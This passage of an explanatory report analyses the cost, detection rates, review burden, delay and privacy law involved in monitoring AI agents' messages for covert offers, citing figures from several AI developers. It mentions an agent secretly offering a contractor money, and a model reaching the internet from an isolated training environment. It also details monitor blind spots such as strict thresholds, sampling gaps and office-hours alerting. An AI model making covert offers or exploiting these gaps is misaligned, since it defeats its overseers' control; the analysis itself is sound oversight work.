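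Some evidence suggests that reading messages in context is worth the extra cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Anthropic's systems for stopping people from getting help with weapons of mass destruction. The older system checked users' prompts and the model's replies separately, while the newer one read each reply together with the conversation before it. The newer system cost about 50% more to run, but testers trying to defeat it found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system and two in the newer one, and each system protected a different model.

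Context matters more as agents work for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

### What developers report spending

The developers' own figures for computing overhead range from about 1% to over 20%. The two figures for Anthropic in this table come from *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that reviews how the large AI companies screen their traffic.

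| System | What it screens | Computing overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Conversations, for dangerous requests and answers | 23.7% |
| Anthropic's later system (2026) | Conversations, for dangerous requests and answers | Roughly 1% |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring (August 2026) | Models' tool use, reasoning and whole runs | Roughly 20% |

The OpenAI figure comes from the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which gives the overhead as a share of the computing that OpenAI monitors. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads.

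Anthropic's later system shows how cheap screening can become, but OpenAI's is closer to what a monitor for covert offers would need. *Exstill*'s figures concern people misusing a model. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reviews Anthropic's system and a similar one from Google, and points out that neither deals with a model that is itself misaligned. A monitor for covert offers also has to read the agent's instructions, which adds to its cost.

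If a company spends $1 million a month running its agents, a 20% monitoring overhead adds $200,000 and a 1% overhead adds $10,000. These percentages also depend on the cost of the monitored model, so a company that uses a small, cheap model for its agents and a large one for its monitor could easily pay more than 20%.

OpenAI now incurs this overhead on much of its traffic. By late October 2026, it was monitoring every reinforcement-learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model at the time. It also monitored all internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company monitors all tool use in Astra's external deployment, "with significant compute cost". By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was monitoring most of the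 settings in which it or its customers used its frontier models. These statements refer to automated screening, and people read only a small part of the screened traffic.

### A cheap first pass

Anthropic's later system and OpenAI's agent monitoring both save money by using a cheap check to decide what a more expensive one should read. In an intermediate version of Anthropic's system, the first check cost about a third as much as the second and passed on roughly 10% of the traffic. If the second check costs 1 unit per conversation, the average cost is

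1/3 + (10% × 1) ≈ 0.43

The two checks together therefore cost less than half as much as running the second on everything. The first check accounts for about 77% of the total, so making it cheaper would save much more than sending fewer conversations to the second. Cunningham and colleagues made their first check cheaper by using an activation probe, which reuses calculations that the monitored model has already made. The resulting system cost less than a fortieth as much as running their original conversation classifier on everything.

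Screening flags with a second AI model before people review them can also save reviewers' time. Suppose the monitor with the 82% and 5% rates sends its 50,000 daily flags to a second model, which reads 20,000 tokens of context for each. This uses a billion tokens a day and costs $1,000 at the assumed price. If the second model dismisses 98% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real offers, people review about 1,000 false alarms and seven real offers a day. Their work falls from 4,200 hours a day to 84, and the second model wrongly dismisses an average of less than one real offer a day.

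Those rates are invented, and they could be too optimistic if the two models' errors are correlated. A second model that flags the same honest weekend fees as the first will dismiss few of the false alarms. It also cannot catch anything the first pass missed, so with a first-pass detection rate of 82%, about two covert offers a day escape however good the second model is.

The operator therefore has to choose carefully which cases to pass on for further review. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a Google system that uses two thresholds. A probe settles cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model examines those in between. Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the language model, which raises the cost.

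A wide band between thresholds can be wasteful. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested two widths on several sets of text. On most of the sets, the wider band barely changed F1, a score that combines precision with the detection rate. On a set of toxic comments, where the threshold was only 0.15, the wider band ran from 0 to 0.30, so most of the comments went on to the stage that uses the most computation. The average processing time rose from 59 to 75 milliseconds. A monitor for covert offers could have the same problem, because most ordinary emails would presumably get very low scores.

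Google's researchers also count false alarms separately for different kinds of text, including long, randomly chosen traffic and innocent examples that are hard to tell from harmful ones. Separate counts would be useful for covert offers too, because a monitor might have a very low false-alarm rate on email as a whole and still flag half of all honest offers of weekend work. That would make it nearly useless to a company that often needs contractors at weekends.

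### Sampling, and stricter checks on some messages

Operators can check a random sample of the messages that the first pass clears. OpenAI sends the next layer of review a random 5% of the activity its probes do not flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The sample gives OpenAI some evidence of what its probes miss, including kinds of misbehaviour they were not trained to recognise.

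However, sampling catches few rare events. In the example of a million messages, the first pass misses about two covert offers a day. Even if the second check never made a mistake, a 5% sample would find one of them roughly every eleven days and require nearly 50,000 extra checks a day. Planting known offers would give the company a much faster estimate of its detection rate, but only for the kinds of offer it thought to plant.

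A company can instead put more monitoring effort into the messages most likely to matter, such as payments and messages to new recipients. A payment is hard to reverse, and a first approach to a stranger usually has to be explicit. Suppose these make up 5% of the traffic but contain six of the ten covert offers. The company could use a low threshold for flagging them, with the 82% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, and a high threshold for everything else, with a 40% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

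| Policy | Real offers flagged, out of 10 | False alarms per day | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient threshold for every message | 8.2 | 50,000 | 4,200 hours |
| Lenient only for payments and new recipients | 6.5 | 3,450 | 290 hours |
| Strict threshold for every message | 4.0 | 1,000 | 84 hours |

The mixed policy finds about four-fifths as many offers as the lenient one, using 7% of the review time. This result depends heavily on the assumption that covert offers are concentrated in the riskier traffic. If they were spread evenly, the mixed policy would find only about 4.2 and would hardly be better than the strict threshold.

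The contractor in the server example is an existing supplier, so the email offering him £300 would get only the strict check. The payment would get closer attention a week later, after the weekend when the server should have been off. A company could reduce this risk by also applying the lenient threshold to any message about a subject the agent has direct instructions on, such as the server. Someone would have to keep a list of those subjects up to date.

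OpenAI also varies its checks by risk. Traffic from frontier training and from employees' use of Codex skips the probes and goes straight to an AI reviewer. NDTV Profit reports that the reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Less frequent checks cost less but give an agent more time to act before anyone notices.

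### The price of a deep investigation

Deep investigation costs far more than routine screening. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their six-day investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. That is roughly $300 per transcript for about 1,300 transcripts, though some of the credits went on analysing the message board.

At the assumed $1 per million tokens, reading a five-million-token transcript once would cost $5. The investigators spent much more because their AI analysts often managed large groups of other agents that searched and compared the same material. Their model may also have cost more than $1 per million tokens.

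The $400,000 is therefore a guide to the cost of investigating a serious incident. A company could not investigate every flag this way, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% that would cost about $300,000 a day. It could afford to investigate in depth the few flags that reviewers confirmed, provided it had kept the records.

### Delay and interrupted work

Automated checks add little delay to an email. A supplier would not notice even a tenth of a second, although that delay could be awkward in a phone negotiation. Human review takes much longer because a flagged message can wait in a queue for hours, even if a reviewer needs only five minutes to read it. A supplier's quote may expire in the meantime.

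An operator can avoid the delay by letting messages go out immediately and reviewing them afterwards. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors took 15 minutes to detect a model reaching the internet from a training environment that should have been isolated, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That was fast enough for OpenAI to intervene in the training run, but a contractor who received a covert offer by email might have read it and agreed within those 18 minutes.

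Small false-alarm rates add up over a job. If a job involves five messages and the monitor wrongly holds 5% of innocent ones, about 23% of honest jobs will be interrupted at least once, assuming the errors are independent. If it wrongly holds 0.1%, about 0.5% will be. Anthropic's two systems show how much improvement is possible. The first increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on real traffic, which would mean about 3,800 wrongful blocks per million messages. The later one refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month, which would mean about 500.

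Blocking a legitimate email can also cause problems beyond the time spent releasing it. An offer of £300 for urgent weekend work may be useless by Monday, and a contractor who keeps receiving messages late may find another client. Managers could respond by approving flagged messages without reading them, or by letting agents bypass the monitor on urgent jobs.

### Reviewers who rarely find anything

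A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag gets through 96 in an eight-hour day. That reviewer would find a covert offer about once every three months with a 5% false-alarm rate, and about once every 1.3 days with a 0.1% rate. Anthropic's experiment with permission requests suggests that reviewers would stop paying attention at the 5% rate, because real offers would be so rare.

Lowering the threshold to catch more offers could therefore backfire, because the extra false alarms might make reviewers miss more than the monitor gained.

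False alarms already prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for all its traffic. Only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. Other alerts go out during office hours, and paging is switched off for employees' use of Codex. If a purchasing company also limited alerts to office hours, an alert about its server on Friday evening would wait until Monday. The company could have the system automatically hold flagged messages until someone could review them, but this would also delay legitimate weekend work.

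### Reading what outsiders write

Monitoring an agent's messages also means reading other people's. The agent's emails often quote earlier replies, and Raghav's experiment suggests that a monitor works better when it also has the incoming messages. The contractor might have mentioned an illness to explain a late job, without expecting an AI model and a team of reviewers to read it. With a 5% false-alarm rate, employees would read 50,000 innocent messages a day, so reducing false alarms also protects privacy.

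Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, a company needs a lawful basis for reading messages that contain information about an identifiable person. Consent is a weak basis if the contractor would lose the work by refusing. A company would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests", which requires that the monitoring be necessary for a genuine purpose and that the contractor's rights not outweigh that purpose. Preventing bribery is a plausible purpose, but the company would also have to explain why it could not achieve the same result by reading less.

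The company must also tell people about the monitoring, collect no more personal data than it needs, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. It needs an additional legal ground to process health information, and it may have to assess the risks in writing before it starts large-scale monitoring. If the contractor asks for a copy of his data, the copy may include the monitor's score for his messages. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, so a company should not automatically end someone's contract because of a flag.

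Separate laws cover interception. UK rules let businesses monitor communications on their own systems for certain purposes, including detecting crime and unauthorised use, if they make reasonable efforts to inform the system's users. US federal law generally allows interception if one party consents, and a company can usually consent to monitoring its own AI agent's email. Some states, including California, require everyone's consent for at least some communications. California courts have disagreed about whether a software supplier that analyses a company's customer chats counts as a third party, which could matter to a company that rents its monitor from an AI provider.

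If each of the agent's emails already carries a notice with an address for complaints, the company could add that software and staff may read replies. Someone who writes to the company first would not have seen the notice, so the company would need to put it on its contact page too. Some people who read it might write less openly.

Privacy commitments can limit what a monitor detects. OpenAI has promised some customers that it will retain none of their data, so the system that monitors their agents can have less context to work with. The system also does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's reviewers, but it can pause a conversation, and business customers can choose to receive alerts. This keeps customers' correspondence away from OpenAI's staff, but each customer then has to find people to review the alerts.

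The same conflict affects how long a company keeps its records. Data-protection law makes it hard to justify keeping a contractor's letters indefinitely in case a better monitor becomes available. A company could keep flagged messages and payment records for longer and delete the rest after a few months, but it could then no longer find old offers in the deleted messages that its monitor had missed.
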